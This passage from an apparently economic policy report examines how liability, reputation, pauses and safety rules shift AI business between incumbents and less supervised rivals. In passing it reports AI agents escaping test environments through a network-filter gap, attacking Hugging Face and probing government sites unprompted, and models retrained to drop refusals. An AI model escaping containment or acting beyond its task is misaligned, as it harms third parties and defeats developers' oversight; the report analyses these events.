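|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $300 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| $1 billion or more | $10 million | $20 million |

Precautions are worth their cost to firms with at least $250 million in assets under the negligence rule, compared with $500 million under strict liability. The middle firm therefore spends the $5 million only under the negligence rule. That rule leads more mid-sized firms to take precautions, but the smallest firm doesn't spend the money under either rule.

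Liability can take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large rival's, even though the small firm's limited assets cap what it can lose. Under strict liability, the large firm pays $5 million for precautions and expects to pay another $10 million in damages, which together equal 0.075% of its revenue if that revenue is $20 billion. The small firm expects to lose 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, which would be 2% of its revenue if it sold $50 million a year. Without the cap, it would bear $15 million, or 30% of its revenue.

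A large firm is worse off than a small one when harm grows with use. If each user adds a similar risk of a lawsuit, a company with 400 times the sales faces about 400 times the claims, and it has enough money to pay them all.

### Insurance and other remedies

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss is $20 million. Without insurance, a firm with $50 million in assets expects to lose only $1 million, so $19 million of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims.

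Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check a firm's precautions, it can charge $10 million to a firm that takes them and $20 million to one that doesn't, and the firm will choose to be careful. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm may take even less care than before. Insurers can check a sprinkler system easily, but they would find it much harder to check how a company trains an AI model.

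Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who would gladly pay the $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) later warned that both requirements can keep out firms with low assets that ought to be in the business. For the small developer in the example, compulsory insurance and precautions would cost $15 million, which many investors would refuse to pay. A government that stops small firms from escaping liability may therefore protect the incumbent.

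Even the largest developers could not pay the full damages for the worst outcomes. Amodei estimates that the swarm of rogue agents he fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, more than the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand. The company could raise more, but probably not in the week after such an accident.

The chief executives of rich companies have a financial reason to want weaker liability, but Amodei opposes weakening it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that AI laws should leave existing liability intact and that complying with a safety law should not by itself protect a company from a lawsuit. That position would cost Anthropic more than it would cost a start-up with no assets to seize, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to burden rivals.

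### Hazardous work and small firms

If liability deters large firms more than small ones, hazardous work should shift to small firms as liability grows. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this shift in the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards such as toxic dust, which can make workers ill decades after they breathe it in. By then, a small company may have closed or paid out its profits. A large company expects to still exist when the claims arrive, so it has a reason to hand the dangerous task to a separate firm.

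Researchers used a regression to relate the entry of small firms to how hazardous each industry was for its workers. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%. In a later summary of the work, they linked the increase to new liability rules in the early 1970s.

The estimate is large, but other changes in the same years may explain part of it. Congress created the federal workplace-safety agency in 1970, and large employers may also have wanted to move dangerous jobs out of its inspectors' sight. The new firms also may not have threatened the old ones. A company that takes over the dirtiest step of a manufacturer's production is a supplier, and the manufacturer can still dominate its market.

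A later study of American pollution laws found less of a shift toward small firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared states that made polluters strictly liable for toxic releases with states that did not, and followed the same states as their laws changed. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown. This suggests that liability can change which firms take the risks without attracting many new ones, and can still make the industry as a whole safer.

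### The price of a good name

Carmakers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty when they recalled their products, according to *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006), which studied recalls of cars sold in the United States from 1975 to 1999. The paper tested two opposing predictions. A good reputation could help a company through an accident, because people are slow to change their minds about it, or it could make things worse, because customers expected better.

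Customers punished a carmaker less if few rivals had an equally good name, presumably because they had few comparable alternatives. They also punished a company less if it specialized in a clearly defined kind of car than if it made all kinds. By this reasoning OpenAI is exposed, since it sells general-purpose models and a disappointed business can move to Claude or Gemini within weeks. But the result may depend on whether the reputation is the firm's or the product's, since Majid and Rhee (2018) found in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* that the two can have opposite effects.

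Campaigners have reason to target large, well-known companies. A boycott takes about as much organising against a small company as against a large one, but targeting the large one brings more press coverage and, if it gives in, more change. In *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (2009), Michael Lenox and Charles Eesley studied environmental campaigns against American companies between 1988 and 2003 and found that larger companies and heavier polluters were more likely to become targets.

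Good behaviour does not seem to protect companies from protest. Brayden King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found in *Good Firms, Good Targets* (2015) that companies were more likely to face boycotts if they had better reputations or publicised their good works more. A company that advertises its principles gives campaigners a standard to hold it to. In September 2025, protesters who wanted to stop the race to build more powerful AI held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two developers that talk a great deal about safety.

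In *Order in the Court* (2018), McDonnell and King examined more than 500 employment-discrimination suits from 1998 to 2008. Prestigious employers were less likely to lose, but they were punished more harshly when they did. If AI cases follow the same pattern, OpenAI's fame would help it while the facts are in doubt but lead to a harsher punishment if it lost.

### Google's caution before ChatGPT

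Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on Meena, which Google described in a January 2020 paper. They pressed the company to let the public use Meena and its successor, LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused and, at least once, said the chatbot fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters.

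OpenAI was much smaller than Google when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two weeks later, Google employees asked their bosses whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information, and so had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to CNBC.

In February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement in which Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT often made similar mistakes, but OpenAI's backers hardly seemed to mind.

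Investors may have been reacting less to the error than to Google's rush to catch up. Google also had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot costs more to run than a search engine and gives people fewer advertisements to click on. Small companies can be cautious too. Anthropic, then about a year old, had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly because it did not want to speed up an AI race.

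Google's executives said at the time that concern for the company's reputation was one reason it delayed releasing a chatbot. The delay let a newcomer, OpenAI, introduce ChatGPT, the product that most people now associate with AI. This is the industry's clearest case of pressure on an incumbent making room for an entrant, although Google stayed in the market.

### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

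Character.AI could release chatbots that Google was unwilling to release. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in March 2023, when it had almost no revenue. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehired its founders, De Freitas and Shazeer, along with some of their staff. Much of the money was used to buy out Character.AI's investors.

Two months later, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters. Other families also sued. In late 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases on confidential terms.

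Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Attorneys general in 42 states and territories then objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

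Small firms do not always escape attention. Character.AI was far smaller than Google, but the deaths of children brought it as much scrutiny as many incumbents get. In the invented example at the start of the report, the entrant's expected losses were $0.10 per $100 of sales. A small company whose product attracts vulnerable users could face losses many times that.

Character.AI's lack of assets limited what people could recover. If ten claimants had each won $10 million, the whole $32 million bid would have covered less than a third of what they were owed, and in an American bankruptcy, lawyers and lenders with collateral usually get paid first. A buyer in such a sale normally takes the business free of most old claims. Character.AI says its service will keep running, so the product may continue under an owner that isn't liable to the people the company harmed.

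Garcia also sued Google, and Google joined the January settlement. Shavell lists shared liability among the remedies for judgment-proof firms, because it gives a rich company with some control over a poor one a reason to insist on care. The remedy moves part of the newcomer's burden to the incumbent. It could also make incumbents wary of licensing technology from risky start-ups or investing in them, and start-ups need that money.

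OpenAI faces similar lawsuits over the deaths of ChatGPT users, and it has much more money for claimants to pursue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, more than ten times what MiniMax spent on a year of research computing. That case was about copyright, not safety, but it shows how much plaintiffs can get from a rich developer.

This does not prove that lawsuits bankrupted Character.AI. The company had also lost its founders and given up much of its young audience, and larger companies had begun offering their own companion chatbots.

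### What incumbents held back in 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, both leading American developers slowed parts of their work.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some frontier training | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of a coming model |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got out of its test environment |
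| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next frontier model | Better security and alignment |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the first pause to the attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

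OpenAI's September training pause began after an agent used a gap in its test environment's network filter to reach a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one. Its products stayed on sale throughout. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

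OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Anthropic's delay is longer and was not prompted by a particular incident. Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. All of the company's existing products remain on sale.

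The pressure on OpenAI came mostly from outside the law. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes demands from lawmakers and technology experts, while President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Pressure also came from OpenAI's own people. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company's more cautious tone followed resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. A small foreign developer whose agents escaped from a test might not have had to tell anyone.

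### Whether rivals gained

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI had a reason to stress this harm because it was arguing for rules that would bind its competitors.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of what it would sacrifice in a six-week delay. At its third-quarter rate, it spends about $4.6 billion on computing and infrastructure in that time. If a tenth of that capacity sat idle, the waste would be about $460 million. Anthropic could probably keep most of it in use by serving customers or testing existing models. The lost time would be more serious. If the nearest challenger were six months behind, the delay could erase about a quarter of Anthropic's lead.

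OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn, but factors other than the pauses could explain this. Siddiqui reports that by 11 September OpenAI had already stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing capacity. Customers were also disappointed with GPT-6.2. Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's before either pause, so the pauses cannot have caused that.

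Google was the company gaining share during those months, so if the pauses helped anyone, the evidence suggests they helped another incumbent. Money that moves between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changes which of them leads, but doesn't make it easier for a newcomer to displace them. A pause by the leading companies may even slow some challengers, because followers save money by copying what the leaders have already done.

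A pause also does less harm to a company that is doing well. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it called for everyone to slow down, with two profitable quarters in a row and an upcoming share sale. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and could less easily spare the time, yet it paused first, which suggests that fear of another accident was a large part of the reason.

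### Limited releases

A developer can also release a powerful model to only a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws for general release. It gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI's June launch was also limited, to customers vetted by the government.

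The argument for giving some companies access first is strongest in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can use a flaw before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen defences before such abilities spread. It makes sense to begin with the companies whose software runs on most of the world's computers.

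The developer loses sales because of this caution, while other incumbents benefit from it. A start-up that competes with CrowdStrike might face a product built with a model the start-up can't buy, and customers would have good reason to choose the product that found more flaws. Six months at that disadvantage could matter a great deal to a young company, though it would also benefit somewhat from the safer software that everyone ends up using.

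A limited release can also protect the developer, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't access. The developer gives up revenue for a while but keeps more of its technical lead. We can't tell from outside how much this affected Anthropic's decision, and a company worried only about hackers would have done the same.

Developers could reduce the harm to start-ups without giving the model to everyone. They could choose partners by published criteria, set aside places for small security firms, and announce a date or a condition for wider access. They would need to spend some time vetting smaller firms, but a security company with 20 employees can be as trustworthy as a bank.

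### Safety as a selling point

A reputation for safety can also increase revenue. In the hypothetical example, the incumbent's expected losses from lawsuits and bad publicity were $0.50 per $100 of sales in a quiet year. It would recover that amount if customers trusted it enough to pay 0.5% more. After the wave of lawsuits, it would need to charge 3% more, which would be much harder with customers who had just read about the lawsuits.

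Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be more careful, and says the effect is strongest in hiring. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Almost every time, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers.

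Mowshowitz likes the idea but sees a weakness in the evidence. Applicants to Anthropic know that it values safety, so they may cite a safety practice to fit in, and the rival company would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Amodei also says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead for its principles "at many points", but Mowshowitz thinks it does so only sometimes.

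In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the government moved to cut the company off. Within days, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. This showed that many people will switch to a developer because they approve of it, although free downloads bring in little money and the dispute was more about how the military could use the model than whether it was safe.

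Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and many of them chose Claude because it writes good code. A bank probably also cares whether its supplier's agents stray from their tasks and attack third parties. No public figures distinguish the effect of that concern from the effect of model quality, so the size of the safety premium is unknown.

Buyers can check an established firm's record, but they have only a newcomer's promises to go on. That advantage may also have helped Google keep its customers after the GDPR. Anthropic, which started in 2021 with a handful of people, still built a reputation for safety, so such a reputation can help a firm enter the market as well as defend its place there. Rhee and Haunschild found that recalls hurt carmakers more when they had good reputations, but Anthropic has not yet faced a similar penalty. Its sales kept growing after it disclosed, in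 the summer of 2026, three cases in which Claude had escaped from outside tests and reached real computer systems.

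## How activity can move to less supervised competitors

When Google declined to release a chatbot, two of its engineers left to found Character.AI, and OpenAI won the first big audience. A law that binds only some suppliers may similarly drive customers, staff and investment to the others, as many American smokers moved to unauthorised e-cigarettes. Economists use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for shifting an activity to escape a rule. Such a shift weakens the regulated firms rather than entrenching them, and it may also harm the public if the firms that grow are more dangerous than those that shrink.

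### When total risk rises

Suppose each use of the incumbents' models carries a risk of 10, in some unit of expected harm, and a safety rule cuts it to 6. A rival outside the rule has a risk of 30 per use. If a share m of all use moves to the rival, the average risk becomes

6(1 − m) + 30m = 6 + 24m

This exceeds the original 10 once m is more than 4/24, or one sixth. More generally, if the incumbents' risk falls from a to b and the rival's risk is c, the break-even share is

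m = (a − b) / (c − b)

| Incumbents' risk after the rule (10 before) | Rival's risk | Share of use that must move before total risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 17% |
| 6 | 100 | 4% |
| 6 | 12 | 67% |
| 6 | 8 | Never |
| 9 | 30 | 5% |

In the fourth row, the rival is more dangerous than the regulated incumbents but safer than the incumbents were before the rule, so switching cannot make things worse overall, however many users switch. In the last row, the rule achieves so little that a small shift to the rival cancels its benefit.

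The calculation assumes that total use stays the same. A rival cheap or convenient enough to attract new users can raise risk even if no one leaves the incumbents. In the first row, that would take new use equal to about 13% of the old total.

### American mortgage lenders after 2008

After the financial crisis, American regulators made banks hold more capital and supervised them more closely. Shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits and so escape most bank regulation, nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015, to about half. But some also introduced fully online applications in those years, so regulation was not the only possible cause.

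Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru separated the two causes in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). They examined four ways in which the burden on banks had grown:

- Banks had to hold more capital.
- New rules made it more expensive to own the right to collect mortgage payments.
- Banks faced lawsuits over their earlier lending.
- One federal supervisor closed in 2011, and its lenders moved to a stricter one.

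Each change affected some counties more than others, depending on which banks operated there. In all four tests, banks retreated most where their burden rose most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Borrowers could apply online in any county, so technology cannot easily explain that pattern.

The four economists built a model of how borrowers choose among banks, online lenders and other shadow banks to estimate what caused the national growth. Online lenders grew even though they charged about 0.15 percentage points more, which implies that borrowers valued the convenience. They estimated that regulation accounted for about 60% of the growth in shadow banking and technology for about 30%.

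The county comparisons are stronger evidence than the 60% figure, which is reliable only if the model includes every important cause. Sarto and Wang (2023) propose falling interest rates as another cause. When rates are high, cheap deposits give banks an advantage over lenders that borrow from investors, and banks lost much of that advantage as rates fell.

The newcomers displaced established lenders. By 2017, Quicken Loans, an online shadow bank, had become the largest US home lender, according to *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019). Seru describes similar shifts in other kinds of lending. In 2013, for example, regulators discouraged banks from making the riskiest loans to indebted companies, and firms such as Jefferies and KKR made them instead.

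Shadow banks could not replace banks in every part of the mortgage market, as Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) documented in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*. A shadow bank has no deposits to fund a loan for 30 years, so it needs to sell the loan. It can usually sell an ordinary mortgage to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but they are not allowed to buy very large mortgages, and banks kept most of that market.

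The evidence is less clear on whether the shift made lending more dangerous. In *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, Begenau and Landvoigt simulated stricter capital rules for banks. Shadow banks grew and borrowed more, but the financial system as a whole became safer. In the model, the stricter rules removed a subsidy that banks had received from deposit insurance, so shadow banks faced less subsidised competition and had less reason to take risks.

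Loosening the rules for some firms can also affect their competitors. In 2004 a federal regulator freed national banks from state laws against predatory lending. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) found that these banks then sold many more mortgages with risky features, such as payments so low that the debt grew. It also found signs that the change affected competing lenders. Demyanyk and Loutskina (2012), who studied mortgage companies before the crisis, concluded that existing rules could have limited the fall in lending standards if regulators had applied them to every kind of lender.

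The rival's risk and the incumbents' risk therefore depend on each other. If competition from a careless rival raised the incumbents' risk from 6 back to 8 in the earlier example, total risk would rise once 9% of use had moved, instead of 17%.

### Taxis and ride-hailing

Many cities used to limit the number of taxis and set their fares. Uber and Lyft let people drive passengers in their own cars and argued that taxi rules did not apply to them because they were technology companies. In New York, Uber's drivers needed a licence from the taxi regulator but not a medallion, the scarce permit that a yellow taxi must have. Medallions sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and less than $200,000 a few years later. By the summer of 2017, Uber was providing more rides in the city than yellow taxis.

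Researchers disagree about how ride-hailing affected road safety. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that traffic deaths rose by about 3% in American cities after ride-hailing arrived, partly because people drove more. Using data from Uber, Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis found that deaths fell by about 4%, as fewer people drove drunk.

Regulators eventually imposed rules on ride-hailing companies. California created a new legal category for them in 2013 and required insurance, vehicle inspections and background checks on drivers. Austin went further and required fingerprints. Uber and Lyft left the city in 2016 and came back a year later, after the Texas legislature overruled the city. New York stopped issuing most new ride-hailing licences in 2018 and then set a minimum pay rate for drivers.

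By then Uber was an incumbent. Juno, a smaller rival in New York, closed in November 2019, and its owner blamed the city's new rules. The gap in the old rules had helped Uber displace the taxis, and closing it late may have helped protect Uber from newer competitors.

### How careful AI developers are

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the few direct comparisons of AI developers' safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

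| Developer | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
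| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leading developers are clearly ahead on safety, so customers who leave them will usually move to a company with weaker practices. But safety practices vary within the second tier. On current harms, which include safety benchmark results and incident handling, Z.ai and Alibaba came close to OpenAI and well ahead of Meta and xAI. They did much worse on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities.

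These grades cannot replace the 6 and the 30 in the earlier calculation. They rest mostly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. The index also graded companies on whether they answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Another criterion was endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is as much a political position as a safety practice. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which by December had the most capable open-weight model.

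Competitors that take less care over safety may already be influencing the companies that take more. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this happened before governments had replaced voluntary promises with anything durable.

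### How close the substitutes are

A customer is more likely to leave a regulated developer if another model is nearly as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day that a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

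The gap has fluctuated without a clear trend. On the day each model's weights came out, the gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro that November. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its own index, and later at four months for the first part of 2026.

The gap is wider in some areas that matter for safety. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for hacking and defending computers. Britain's government testing institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Some of the broad indexes may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on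 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months when the questions were public but 8–10 months when they were secret. One explanation is that developers tune their models to tests they can see.

A model that scores well can still be a poor replacement at work. In June, the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 judged in *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) that Chinese models lost track of long tasks involving many steps and tools. It expected them to take another one to two years to catch up on complex coding, and two to four years to win steady business from large companies around the world, partly because of politics and trust. Two months later, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues were more impressed. They thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

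Open-weight models are also cheaper. According to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), the median open-weight model near the frontier cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in July 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 90% less. Prices for any given level of ability fall fast anyway. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling by a factor of at least nine a year on every test it examined. At that rate, the price halves in about four months, roughly the time an open-weight model takes to catch up.

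Safety costs look small beside these differences. In the invented example at the start of the report, safety pressure cost the incumbent $1.54 per $100 of sales in a quiet year. If the incumbent passed all of that on to customers, each 1% rise in price would have to drive away about 11% of use for one sixth of use to move. Customers who have already turned down a 90% saving are unlikely to leave over a price rise of about 1.5%.

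A delay could matter much more. Suppose a rule made the leading developers wait six months before releasing each new model, while a rival outside the rule was three months behind them. For about three months of each wait, the rival would be selling the better model. The rival might slow down too, because it would have fewer new models to copy, but a long enough wait could still move a lot of business to it.

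### Customers who want fewer restrictions

Some people choose a model because it refuses less. In December 2025, the marketplace OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of OpenRouter's traffic. Role-play made up about half of open-weight model use, and the study suggested that looser content restrictions were part of the attraction. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and enthusiasts, so the share among ordinary users could be very different.

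Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj found more than 8,000 online repositories of models altered in this way and tested 20 of the models. The original models complied with 19% of unsafe requests on average, and the altered ones with 80%.

虎嗅网 cites a figure that Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads of open models on Hugging Face over a year. But downloads don't show how much a model is used, and most people who download one probably choose it because it is free and adaptable. No one seems to have measured how many customers left a developer because a safety rule made its models stricter.

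Even a small number of users switching could matter, because the people who most want to avoid restrictions are more likely than others to do harm. Suppose 1% of use accounts for half of the incumbents' risk. If stricter incumbents turned those users away and they all found a rival that would help them, half of that risk would move with 1% of the use. The break-even share of one sixth would then be badly misleading.

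### Foreign developers and published weights

A developer cannot escape most AI laws by basing itself abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose what it calls systemic risk, but their developers still have duties on copyright and training data. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered frontier models developed or deployed in the state.

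Enforcing these laws is harder. A government can fine a company that has offices, customers or bank accounts within its reach. If the company has none, the government can try to block its product. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the weights of its R1 model stayed online, and within days Microsoft was offering R1 to its cloud customers.

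Microsoft's involvement shows that the law can still reach open-weight models through the companies that host them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Few people own that much hardware, so most users of the largest open-weight models have to go through a hosting company. A law could require hosts to screen requests for misuse, as it could any other supplier, although some hosts would be abroad.

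Small models are harder to supervise because people can run them on their own computers. 虎嗅网 notes that some of Alibaba's Qwen models run on a home computer with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Once someone has downloaded such a model, no regulator can recall it or see how it is used. Governments can influence the developer before it publishes the weights and punish a person who uses the model to commit a crime, but they can do little in between.

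Chinese developers face regulation at home, where companies must assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public. The Future of Life Institute attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's scores to Chinese rules. But the 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in China, so a customer in Ohio who runs a Chinese model's published weights gets little of that protection.

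### Whether rules for leaders help careless rivals

Opponents of AI rules often argue that regulating the leading developers would give the market to careless ones. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper open models even without strict safety laws. A rule could make this much worse only if customers had a close substitute from a supplier the rule didn't cover.

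American and European regulators can reach some of the careless rivals. Of the three companies that failed the AI Safety Index, xAI is American and Mistral is French. A US federal safety law would bind xAI as much as Anthropic, and the EU's AI Act already covers Mistral. An American customer who left Anthropic for Google or Meta would still be using a regulated supplier.

The argument is stronger for open-weight models from China, at least for tasks such as routine coding. It is weakest when the customers are large companies, which want a supplier they can hold to a contract. A bank would have trouble recovering losses caused by an anonymous copy of a model, and little hope of recovering them from a small host with few assets.

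Whether customers switch to a competitor also depends on the type of rule. Disclosure laws cost a leading developer so little that they give customers almost no reason to leave. Orders that take a model off the market give them more reason. The June 2026 freeze on Anthropic's most powerful models applied only to Anthropic, so its foreign competitors could still sell any model they had. If such freezes became common, careful customers might start keeping a downloadable model in reserve, since no government could suspend it.

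### Dangers that appear first at the frontier

Risk per use is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but a poor one for harms that depend on what the most capable model can do. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and some of its runs cost less than $50. No competitor was selling that ability in April 2026, so customers could not have switched to a cheaper one to get it. Supporters of narrow rules therefore argue that regulating a handful of companies covers most of the catastrophic risk.

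This holds only for a time for any one danger. With a lag of six or seven months, open-weight models would match abilities like those of Mythos by October or November. Suppose a new hacking ability stays dangerous for two years, until people have repaired most of the software it threatens. If only covered developers had it for the first six months, the rule would cover a quarter of the dangerous period. Those six months, the "defender's window" that OpenAI describes, would probably matter more than any later six months, because the fewest defences exist then.

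Other risks arise inside the leading companies before they release a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer asking them to, and developers may spend months using a powerful model to build its successor before selling the first model. Customers cannot move these risks to a rival by switching suppliers. Researchers and investors could by leaving for a company that does the same work with less supervision, but that company would also need billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

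An AI company that catches up with a leading developer may handle a dangerous ability worse than the developer that had it first. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment, and all four have published model weights. If one of them had a model next summer that was as capable of cyberattacks as today's best models, it might not test for that ability before publishing the weights, and it could not recall them afterwards.

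## How common standards can help newcomers and careful firms

A safety rule that covers every competitor keeps a careful firm from losing business by being careful, whereas a rule that covers only the leading developers can send their customers to careless rivals. Common standards can also help an unknown company prove that its product is safe, and a demanding standard can reward a newcomer whose technology is better than the incumbents'.

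### When every competitor has to be careful

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each earn $100 million a year before safety costs. Thorough testing costs $20 million and slows releases, so a developer that skips it takes $40 million of profit from a rival that tests. Each developer that skips testing also makes a scandal more likely, and the expected loss of public trust costs A and B $15 million each.

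| What the developers do | A's profit with no rule ($ million) | A's profit with an $80 million fine for skipping tests ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 80 | 80 |
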